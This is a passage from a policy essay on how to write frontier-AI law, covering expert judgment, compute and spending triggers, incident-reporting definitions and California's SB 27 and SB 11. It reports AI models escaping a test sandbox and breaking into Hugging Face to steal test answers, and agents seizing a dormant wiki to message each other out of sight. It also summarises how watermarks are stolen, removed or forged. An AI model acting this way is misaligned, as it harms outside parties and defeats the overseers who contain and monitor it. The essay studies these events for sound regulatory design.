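Only the last of these is a technical safeguard. Training models to refuse harmful requests, hardening them against jailbreaks and removing dangerous knowledge were among the 27, but none made the list. Most of the listed measures help someone discover a danger or give someone the authority to act on it.

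The survey supports a mandate less strongly than its percentages suggest. It measured how many experts thought a measure would work, not how much risk it would remove. Uuk and colleagues chose the 27 measures partly because experts had recommended them before, so broad approval was likely. Only about six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. The experts also had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. A drafter can't assume any of this, and some measures depend on it more than others. An audit is little use if the auditor is incompetent, while a ban on firing whistleblowers can do some good even under a weak regulator.

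Experts look much less reliable when they have to choose between specific ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

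Overall agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments in which a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion. It was 68% for those, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left a benchmark of 92 pairs, all easy cases, on which they estimate that experienced researchers agree 77% of the time. A more usual measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

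A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The schedule confirms the ten minutes, with 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. The proposals were also for research, not laws, and researchers who agree can still be wrong. But the task resembles the drafter's, because both involve predicting whether an untried safety idea will succeed. A legislator hearing expert witnesses could use the same method by letting them argue with each other first, then asking how confident they still are and giving little weight to the lukewarm answers.

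AI models cannot yet replace the witnesses. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most of the others were indistinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

Models do far better when somebody can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten measurable failures to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The study did not cover large models or, more importantly, failures that nobody can yet measure, such as a model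 behaving well only during tests. It suggests that the law can require a result and leave the method open where a trustworthy score exists, because good methods may arrive quickly. Naming a method in law is close to guesswork when there is no such score.

### Two early commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security measures and safeguards for each. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones.

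Some of this worked. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. But in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. It also argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued.

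Critics thought Anthropic had given up a promise when keeping it became expensive. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the dropped commitment, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

Anthropic's reasons have different implications for a legislator. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, writing the threshold into a statute won't help, because a court would find it even harder to judge than the company did. But the worry about rivals is an argument for a law, since a law can bind them too. California's SB 53 would not have held Anthropic to its promise, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

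The second commitment is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it can be detected as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The 2024 timetable set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, though the EU has since postponed parts of the Act.

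Marking text shows why "robust" is a difficult word. In one common method, the generator secretly favors half of the vocabulary at each step. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favored half, so 200 words would contain about 100 of them, give or take 7. If marked text takes 70%, it will contain about 140, which chance would almost never produce. Now suppose someone has another program rewrite the passage and replace three-quarters of the words. The expected count falls to 110, and a detector can't safely tell that from ordinary writing. (The percentages are illustrative.)

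Attackers have better methods than rewriting text without knowing how it was marked. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) worked out the hidden pattern of leading text-marking schemes by querying the marked model, for under $50. They could then remove the mark, or forge it on text the model had not written, with an average success rate above 80%. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added noise to marked images and had a model reconstruct them. All four pixel-level schemes they tested were vulnerable.

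Marking still has some value, because most people who post an AI-generated picture never try to remove the mark. But the legislature demanded robustness before anyone had a method that could withstand a determined attacker. The duty applies only "as far as this is technically feasible", so it doesn't require the impossible, but what it does require is unclear. A provider whose mark disappears after one pass through a free rewriting tool can argue, perhaps correctly, that nothing better was feasible.

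### Wait, act or prepare

Some people conclude from cases like these that legislatures should wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view and then argues against it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new regulation until people understand what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors hold that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Their position is much narrower than a general call to wait, since their article favors a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it does not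 specify what regulators should do about them.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting will not produce the missing evidence, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing attorney could later use the documents. A good record can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

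They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their list of 15 objectives includes registering frontier models, documenting security measures and computing power, assessing risks internally and through third parties, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company would look worse if it had documented less than its peers.

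Companies might object that such duties are burdensome or will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already committed to many of the practices, and that if disclosure does lead to stricter law, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. The first answer is weaker because the burden varies a lot across the 15 objectives. Registering a model takes an afternoon, whereas an independent risk assessment requires skilled people and access to the model, and probably causes some delay. A company that must document the risks it finds also still decides how thoroughly to look for them.

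Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate, without committing yet to strict rules. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, rest the case on five assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows when or how it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
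- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Building the institutions to govern it well takes a long time.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. A government can pass a reporting rule in months, but it can't hire enough experts to interpret the reports that quickly. Winter and Bullock recommend giving government the power to gather information, protecting whistleblowers, sharing information with allies, building the capacity to test models before release, and drawing up voluntary security standards for the whole supply chain. They would also put important definitions outside the statute, where officials can update them faster. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and the burden on developers would be negligible.

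This overlaps with the process rules that Casper and colleagues favor, but it emphasizes what the government can do more than what companies must write down. It is hard to object to, partly because it postpones the difficult decision. A well-staffed agency still needs a legal power to stop something and a reason to use it, and companies will contest both when the agency tries to act.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for similar restraint in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to understand a neural network by examining its internal workings, and Amodei hopes it will eventually work like a brain scan that reveals dangerous tendencies in a model. He opposed requiring such scans by law at that stage because the practice was too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law should require. He proposed that companies disclose their safety practices,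 including how they use interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from one another.

This is a convincing objection to a specific mandate. A duty to "conduct an interpretability check" in 2025 would have let each company decide what counted as one. But Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, a legislature that waits for the method to mature may lose its chance to act. That is a good reason to do something soon, but it doesn't make the scan work. It supports measures that help even if interpretability falls short, such as slowing down or preparing to intervene.

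### What a wrong choice costs

The disagreement is easier to follow with numbers, all of them invented. Suppose a measure has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it brings a benefit of 10. It costs 1 either way. If it fails, it also blocks a better measure, at a loss of 6. The expected value is

0.4 × 10 − 1 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.6

so the legislature should leave it alone. Now suppose that the law is easy to repeal, which cuts the loss from failure to 1:

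0.4 × 10 − 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.4

The measure is no more likely to work than before, but it has become worth adopting.

If a measure has benefit *B*, cost *C* and loss from failure *L*, adopting it is better than doing nothing when its chance of working is above (*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*). That threshold is 7/16, or about 44%, for the law that is hard to repeal and 2/11, or about 18%, for the easily repealed one. The researchers in TASTE disagreed so often that a committee is unlikely to be able to tell a measure with a 40% chance of working from one with a 50% chance, but it can much more easily tell whether a law will be hard to undo.

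A failed measure can block a better one because legislators think they have dealt with the problem and move on. Companies that have paid to comply may also defend the old rule against a new one, especially if smaller competitors find the old rule harder to meet.

The legislature could also wait a year. Suppose it will then know for certain whether the measure works, and will adopt it only if it does. If the delay doesn't reduce the benefit, waiting is worth 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 3.6, which is more than even the easily repealed law is worth. If the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 6, waiting is worth only 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 2.0, and acting now is better. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the benefit after the delay is still more than 7. If the year brings no new evidence, the legislature faces the same uncertainty with a smaller possible benefit.

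So people who want to wait a year have to believe that the delay would do little harm and would produce useful evidence. Casper and colleagues doubt that much evidence would emerge unless the law makes companies disclose more, and people who expect dangerous AI soon doubt that the delay would be harmless enough. Winter and Bullock would reduce the harm from a wrong choice by making rules easier to change and training the officials who would change them.

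The safest measures to write into law early are cheap, easy to reverse, and useful even if the theory behind them is wrong. Incident reporting fits well, because if the categories turn out to be badly chosen, the state has wasted some paperwork but learned which incidents it should have asked about. Whistleblower protection, registration, and funding to hire government testers do not depend on any technical forecast. Basic security for model weights is also a reasonable early choice, because computer security is an older field and its measures are more likely to work.

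Named technical methods, such as a marking scheme, a list of exam questions or a specific kind of interpretability scan, are the worst measures to require in advance. They may not work, and companies will build systems around them that they won't want to replace. If a legislature still wants to require one, it should put the method in a regulation or schedule that officials can change, and keep only the purpose in the statute.

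### California's SB 27 and SB 11

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which aims to slow recursive self-improvement until developers can evaluate and manage the risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofits Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor the bill, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

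Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support SB 27 and have advised Secure AI Project on it, describe the bill's main provisions in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 1, 2027, the largest developers could use only a limited percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research. During the wait, they could still train and evaluate the model, use it for safety and security, and sell access to customers. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

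The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the California Office of Emergency Services could intervene from July 2027 when AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control over their systems. The office could limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, risk mitigation and serving customers.

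The monthly reports easily pass the test for an early mandate. They cost little and would give the office the figures it needs to set sensible limits. Apart from their use in verification, Lifland and colleagues expect them to account for only a small part of the bill's effect. The reports would still be worth having if every other part of the bill failed.

The safety minimum is harder to defend. It fixes an amount of computing power, but the value of safety research depends on which research is done, and experienced researchers often disagree about which research is worth doing. A developer could fill the quota with large, uninformative experiments, or relabel work it was going to do anyway. Letting the office set the figure makes it easy to correct, but the office would still need a way to judge whether the computing power did any good.

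Unlike most countermeasures, the cap and the delay don't require anyone to know in advance which safeguard will work, and they give people time to find out. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain as much as a year, on a quite optimistic view. Researchers could use that time for safety work, and governments could use it to seek broader agreements. Officials can also quickly shorten a delay or raise a cap that proves too strict. But both measures burden developers much more than a reporting requirement does, and the state can't give back lost research time. California will have imposed that burden for very little benefit if the time passes without useful safety work or if rivals the law doesn't cover catch up.

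The measures could also fail to slow anything down. Both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving fast enough for a new small model to beat a large model old enough to be allowed under a delay of several months. A cap on the share of computing power used for research also allows more research when a developer buys chips for other purposes. Under a 30% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 300,000 for research, or 600,000 if it bought another million to serve customers. The cap would therefore restrain a research-heavy company more than a larger competitor with a big customer business.

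Supporters mostly argue that time is short. In *RTFB* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. In terms of the invented numbers, his estimate of the harm from waiting has risen, even if his estimate of the bill's chance of working has not. Lifland and colleagues also worry that even April 2027 could be too late.

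That argument depends on the forecast. If the forecast is right, a crude restriction now may be better than a precise one in 2029. If it is several years too early, California could first collect the reports and train the people who would read them. A sensible compromise would be to require the reports immediately, set a short delay that expires unless lawmakers renew it, and postpone the safety minimum until the office can describe what would meet it.

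A second bill, SB 11, would go further and impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. It appears to be the proposal by State Senator Jerry McNerney that The San Francisco Focal describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes the package's moratorium as temporary. A moratorium doesn't require legislators to predict which safeguard will work or fill in blank percentages, but it has the largest immediate downside of any measure here. It also needs a rule for when it ends. A fixed date limits the damage if the bill is a mistake. A condition such as "until developers can show that self-improvement is safe" would bring back the original problem, because nobody yet knows what evidence would show that.

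### The testing clause with room for correction

The management version of the testing clause leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Naming better ones in the statute would mean guessing which will still be informative in two years. The drafter can add this instead:

> The developer must give the regulator the results of every test for dangerous capabilities that it ran on the model, including tests it did not rely on, and must report any safeguard that fails after release. The regulator may order developers to run an additional test or apply an additional safeguard. An order expires after two years unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

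The first sentence gives the regulator evidence that waiting would not. If a developer ran six tests and built its framework around the two that its model passed, the regulator would see the other four. The power to issue orders lets someone name a measure once there is a reason to prefer it, and the expiry date keeps a bad choice from lasting. Two years may be too long for a test and too short for a security control that takes a year to install, so a careful drafter might set a different period for each. The addition would do little unless the regulator could interpret test results, and it still applies only to a "new frontier model", which the clause does not yet define.

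## Defining who and what the duty covers

The testing clause applies to a "new frontier model", but two reasonable judges could disagree about which models qualify. The drafter needs a trigger, the condition that brings a company, a model or an event under a duty. Danger itself would be the ideal trigger, but nobody can measure it directly, so legislatures use a proxy, something measurable that they expect to correlate with danger.

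### Compute and revenue

All four laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, though the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the underlying legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". California's threshold is 10²⁶, plus $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties, and New York and Illinois use the same two figures.

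Compute has real advantages as a trigger. A developer can work it out before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Training on this scale is also so expensive that universities and most startups stay outside the law without having to ask for an exemption. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active ones count. A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore takes

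6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while the American laws would not treat it as a frontier model. Its developer could train it on up to 83 trillion tokens before reaching California's line.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation because the largest developers seldom publish both numbers, so any count of the models above each line is an estimate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) could not tell whether OpenAI's o1 or o3 had passed 10²⁶. They put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover more companies. More than 30 providers received the European Commission's first requests for information in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), though the Commission has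 not published the list and some of the providers may have no model above 10²⁵.

California may soon have two compute thresholds. SB 27, the bill to slow self-improving AI, would apply its research limits at 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53's threshold stays at 10²⁶ unless the legislature acts on the yearly recommendations it has requested.

Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already have their accounts audited. A revenue threshold also spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model as dangerous as any of Google's. Under SB 53, the startup would have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but it would not need a safety framework.

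### How compute and danger come apart

Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, can produce a capable model with relatively little compute. Suppose the model above writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and a model with 20 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the EU's figure. Writing the text takes the large model another 4 × 10²⁴, since this involves making predictions but not updating its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among the things a statute has to decide whether to count. Counting it makes no difference here, because the total of 5.2 × 10²⁴ is still only about half the EU's figure, even though the small model may have picked up much of the large one's skill.

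Small models can be strong. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training the mini models took more than 10²⁶ operations.

A different problem comes from later training, in which developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. This used to take about 1% of the compute, but by 2025 observers guessed that it took 10 to 20% and expected the share to grow. SB 53 sensibly counts later training toward its threshold, but it counts every operation equally. If later training made up 20% of the total, the total for the model above would rise from 3.6 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would still be less than half of California's threshold, even if the extra training took the model from mediocre to excellent at hacking.

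Models also use compute when they run. Many now reason at length before they answer, and do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. A 1,000-token answer from the model above takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take a thousand times as many. Neither changes the training compute. Whoever runs the model decides how long it reasons, so a model that is fairly harmless in one user's hands could be quite useful to another with a bigger budget.

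A drafter can settle some of these questions with definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count a training run that crashes and restarts, an experiment that yields nothing, or a model that keeps learning after its release. Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer close to the threshold will argue for whichever one keeps it below. Two states with the same threshold in their statutes could therefore cover different models.

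### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a law misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to match its purpose, so that enforcing the law as written no longer serves that purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points, which were easier to measure. The program learned to drive in circles and crash into other boats because this scored more points than finishing the race.

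A law that uses a compute threshold can be overinclusive, covering what it has no reason to cover, or underinclusive, missing what it should cover. Nearly every simple rule is both, including a speed limit, so a few errors are not a reason to reject a compute threshold. It should be judged on how serious its errors are and how fast they get worse.

Computing thresholds went out of date quickly when the United States used them to try to stop the export of powerful computers in the 1990s. In 1991 the government restricted any computer that could exceed 195 million operations a second. Ordinary machines soon caught up, so the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion in 2000. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls remained in force until 2006, long after they had stopped serving their purpose.

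Raising the threshold dealt with faster machines, but no threshold could have dealt with clusters. Training compute thresholds have the same limitation. A legislature can raise the threshold if ordinary models cross 10²⁶ operations because computing has become cheap, but raising it would make the law worse if small models become dangerous through distillation or long reasoning. A review clause should therefore require a review of whether compute is still the right measure, as well as whether the threshold is right.

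A fixed threshold is likely to cover harmless models as computing gets cheaper and to miss capable ones as methods improve. The article reports that both trends helped cut the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Companies also design products to stay under thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there until the government tightened the rule a year later.

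The article recommends avoiding proxies where practical, reviewing and updating them often, and stating the law's purpose in its text. It notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. They probably help most with vague words, since no judge will read 10²⁶ as 10²⁵ because of a purpose clause. Courts may follow clear wording even when it undermines the law. In 1992, Congress passed a law on digital copying with tape recorders in mind, and excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When a court later had to decide whether the law covered an early MP3 player, it recognized that a narrow reading would leave the statute with little effect, but still followed the plain wording.

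### Capability and spending

A trigger based on tested capability would apply the law to any model that can do something specific and dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. That is much closer to what the legislature cares about, but somebody has to test the model before the law applies, so a developer that runs no tests won't be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A first law is partly meant to produce evidence on those questions, which it can't do if it applies only once the evidence exists.

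Capability works better as a second trigger, adding safeguards for companies that a cruder trigger already covers. Even then, someone other than the developer should be able to decide that a model has reached the capability threshold. The EU has not fully achieved this. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance, and even what "frontier" means.

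Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change too quickly for a rule about each one. A spending trigger works the same whether a company's best model comes from a huge training run, distillation or a new method. Regulating the company can also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of a training technique or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

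Spending can also be a misleading measure. Accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company might move some of that research to an affiliate. A laboratory that reached the frontier cheaply would not be covered, and it might be the one regulators knew least about. The drafter can reduce this risk by covering any company that meets either a spending or a compute condition. California applies its heaviest duties only to companies that meet both a compute and a revenue condition. This spares more companies, but a company can avoid those duties by failing to meet just one condition.

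### The Hugging Face incident

A trigger can also fail because it defines an event too narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that block such activity for ordinary users and intended the test environment to have no internet access. The models left that environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

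Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI reported in August that it had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

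SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which New York and Illinois define in identical words. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth category could therefore apply, and it has three elements.

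| What the definition requires | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but public reports did not show that they tried to hide this | unclear |
| It does so "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI was running an evaluation, but of hacking skill on a set task, not of deception or attacks on real companies | probably |
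| The manner "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The attack showed strong hacking ability but did limited damage | doubtful |

An event has to meet all three. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said this one did not reach the law's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena, who wrote within weeks of the attack, say only that the duty arguably did not apply.

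The last element is more open to dispute than it looks. It depends on what the event demonstrates about risk, not on how much damage the event did. A model that attacks an outside company without instructions seems like fairly good evidence of increased risk, but a developer's lawyers would reply that almost any gain in ability increases the risk a little, and that the legislature can't have wanted a report on each one. A developer that prefers not to report has a respectable argument on at least two of the three elements.

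The more basic problem is that somebody has to investigate an event before they can tell whether it meets the definition. They may need to find out, for example, whether the model hid what it was doing or how much worse the event could have been. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law can't sensibly require it before anyone files one. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary.

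California had other powers. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards and monitoring had let the agents reach outside systems. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. The state knew to investigate because the victim and the developer had both publicly disclosed the breach, although the law did not require either to do so.

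A capability trigger might not have settled matters any sooner. Several experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models appeared to have reached the level OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development. According to a later Fortune article (2026), OpenAI said in August that a different model, the forthcoming Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on it. The experts and OpenAI may both be right, but only OpenAI's judgment could trigger the pause.

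### The European reading

The EU's AI Act defines the incidents that developers must report differently. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require proof of deception, and property damage well below $1 billion can count. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face event was reportable under these rules. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

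Their reading can be challenged, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, also ties the reporting duty to market access. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it. If only the unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, the argument for a duty to report would have been weaker, even though the attack would have been just as serious.

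The AI Office is now testing how far its powers go. OpenAI voluntarily handed over documents, as did Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Other cases also show that the threshold for a serious incident is unclear. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki affair fits any part of the definition. OpenAI filed no formal report for another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If the company over-reported in one case and under-reported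 in the other, it may just have been guessing where the threshold is.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, handles uncertain cases better. Companies that sign it agree to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess their risks. The code also states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives a company's lawyers one less reason to object to filing.

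### The testing clause without "release"

The testing clause would not have covered the Hugging Face event. It requires a developer to publish a framework, run tests and apply safeguards "before releasing" a model, but OpenAI did not plan to release anything by running this test. It was testing a model for dangerous capabilities, as the clause requires. The later addition requires reports of safeguards that fail "after release". A regulator could try to apply that to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the unreleased model.

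Replacing "release" with "testing" would not be enough, since a developer can't finish its tests before it begins them. What it can do beforehand is make sure that the model stays where it belongs. The drafter could add these provisions and delete "after release" from the earlier one:

> A covered developer is a company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $500 million on AI research and development in the previous year, or has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its safety framework must cover every general-purpose model it develops, whether or not it releases the model, and must explain how it will contain the model during tests and internal use. The developer must have these controls in place before the first test for dangerous capabilities. If a model that the developer is testing or using enters another party's computer system without permission, the developer must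 tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. It must list in a monthly summary every other time such a model got around a control. Both duties apply during tests, and even if the model harmed or deceived nobody. These provisions are meant to inform the regulator of dangerous capabilities and failed controls before they cause severe harm.

The $500 million figure is a placeholder, and a legislature should find out what the companies spend before setting the threshold. Because the trigger applies to the company, a large developer's distilled model is covered even if it falls below every compute threshold, while a small company that builds a product on someone else's model is not covered. The drawback is that the framework has to cover many unremarkable models, so it should be allowed to cover them briefly.

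Under this version, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the break-in. The escapes it saw in late May would have appeared in a monthly summary, probably in June, and a regulator who read it could have asked why the evaluation was still running.

The monthly summary also keeps the regulator from being overwhelmed by reports. Dempsey writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that, by one account, the leading developers have had tens of thousands of incidents of models misbehaving. If a developer filed 30,000 separate reports a year and an official spent 20 minutes on each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time staff. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let an agency adjust what companies must report as it learns which events are informative.

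They also warn that a duty to report can discourage a company from looking for problems unless the law sets a minimum standard for the search. The new clause has this weakness. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but when a model gets around a control without affecting anyone else's computers, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. A developer that keeps poor logs would have little to report in its monthly summary.

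## Finding a requirement that outsiders can check

The testing clause now requires a framework, test results, incident reports and a monthly summary, but mostly relies on the developer's word for their contents. The drafter can reduce this problem by asking, for each duty, what someone outside the company could see.

### Three grades of visibility

| Who can see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Anyone outside the company | published frameworks and reports, revenue, the behavior of the public model |
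| Outsiders with the company's cooperation | compute records, test logs, internal policies |
| Hardly anyone today | whether a model's good conduct will last, whether staff take a safeguard seriously |

A researcher with an ordinary account can send 500 dangerous requests to a public model and count the refusals. The company doesn't need to cooperate, though it can stop the test by closing the account. But the researcher is testing only the finished product, and may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

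Outsiders can check much of what matters for safety only if the company cooperates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Nobody outside the company could work out these figures. Even when a company cooperates, the public may not see much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

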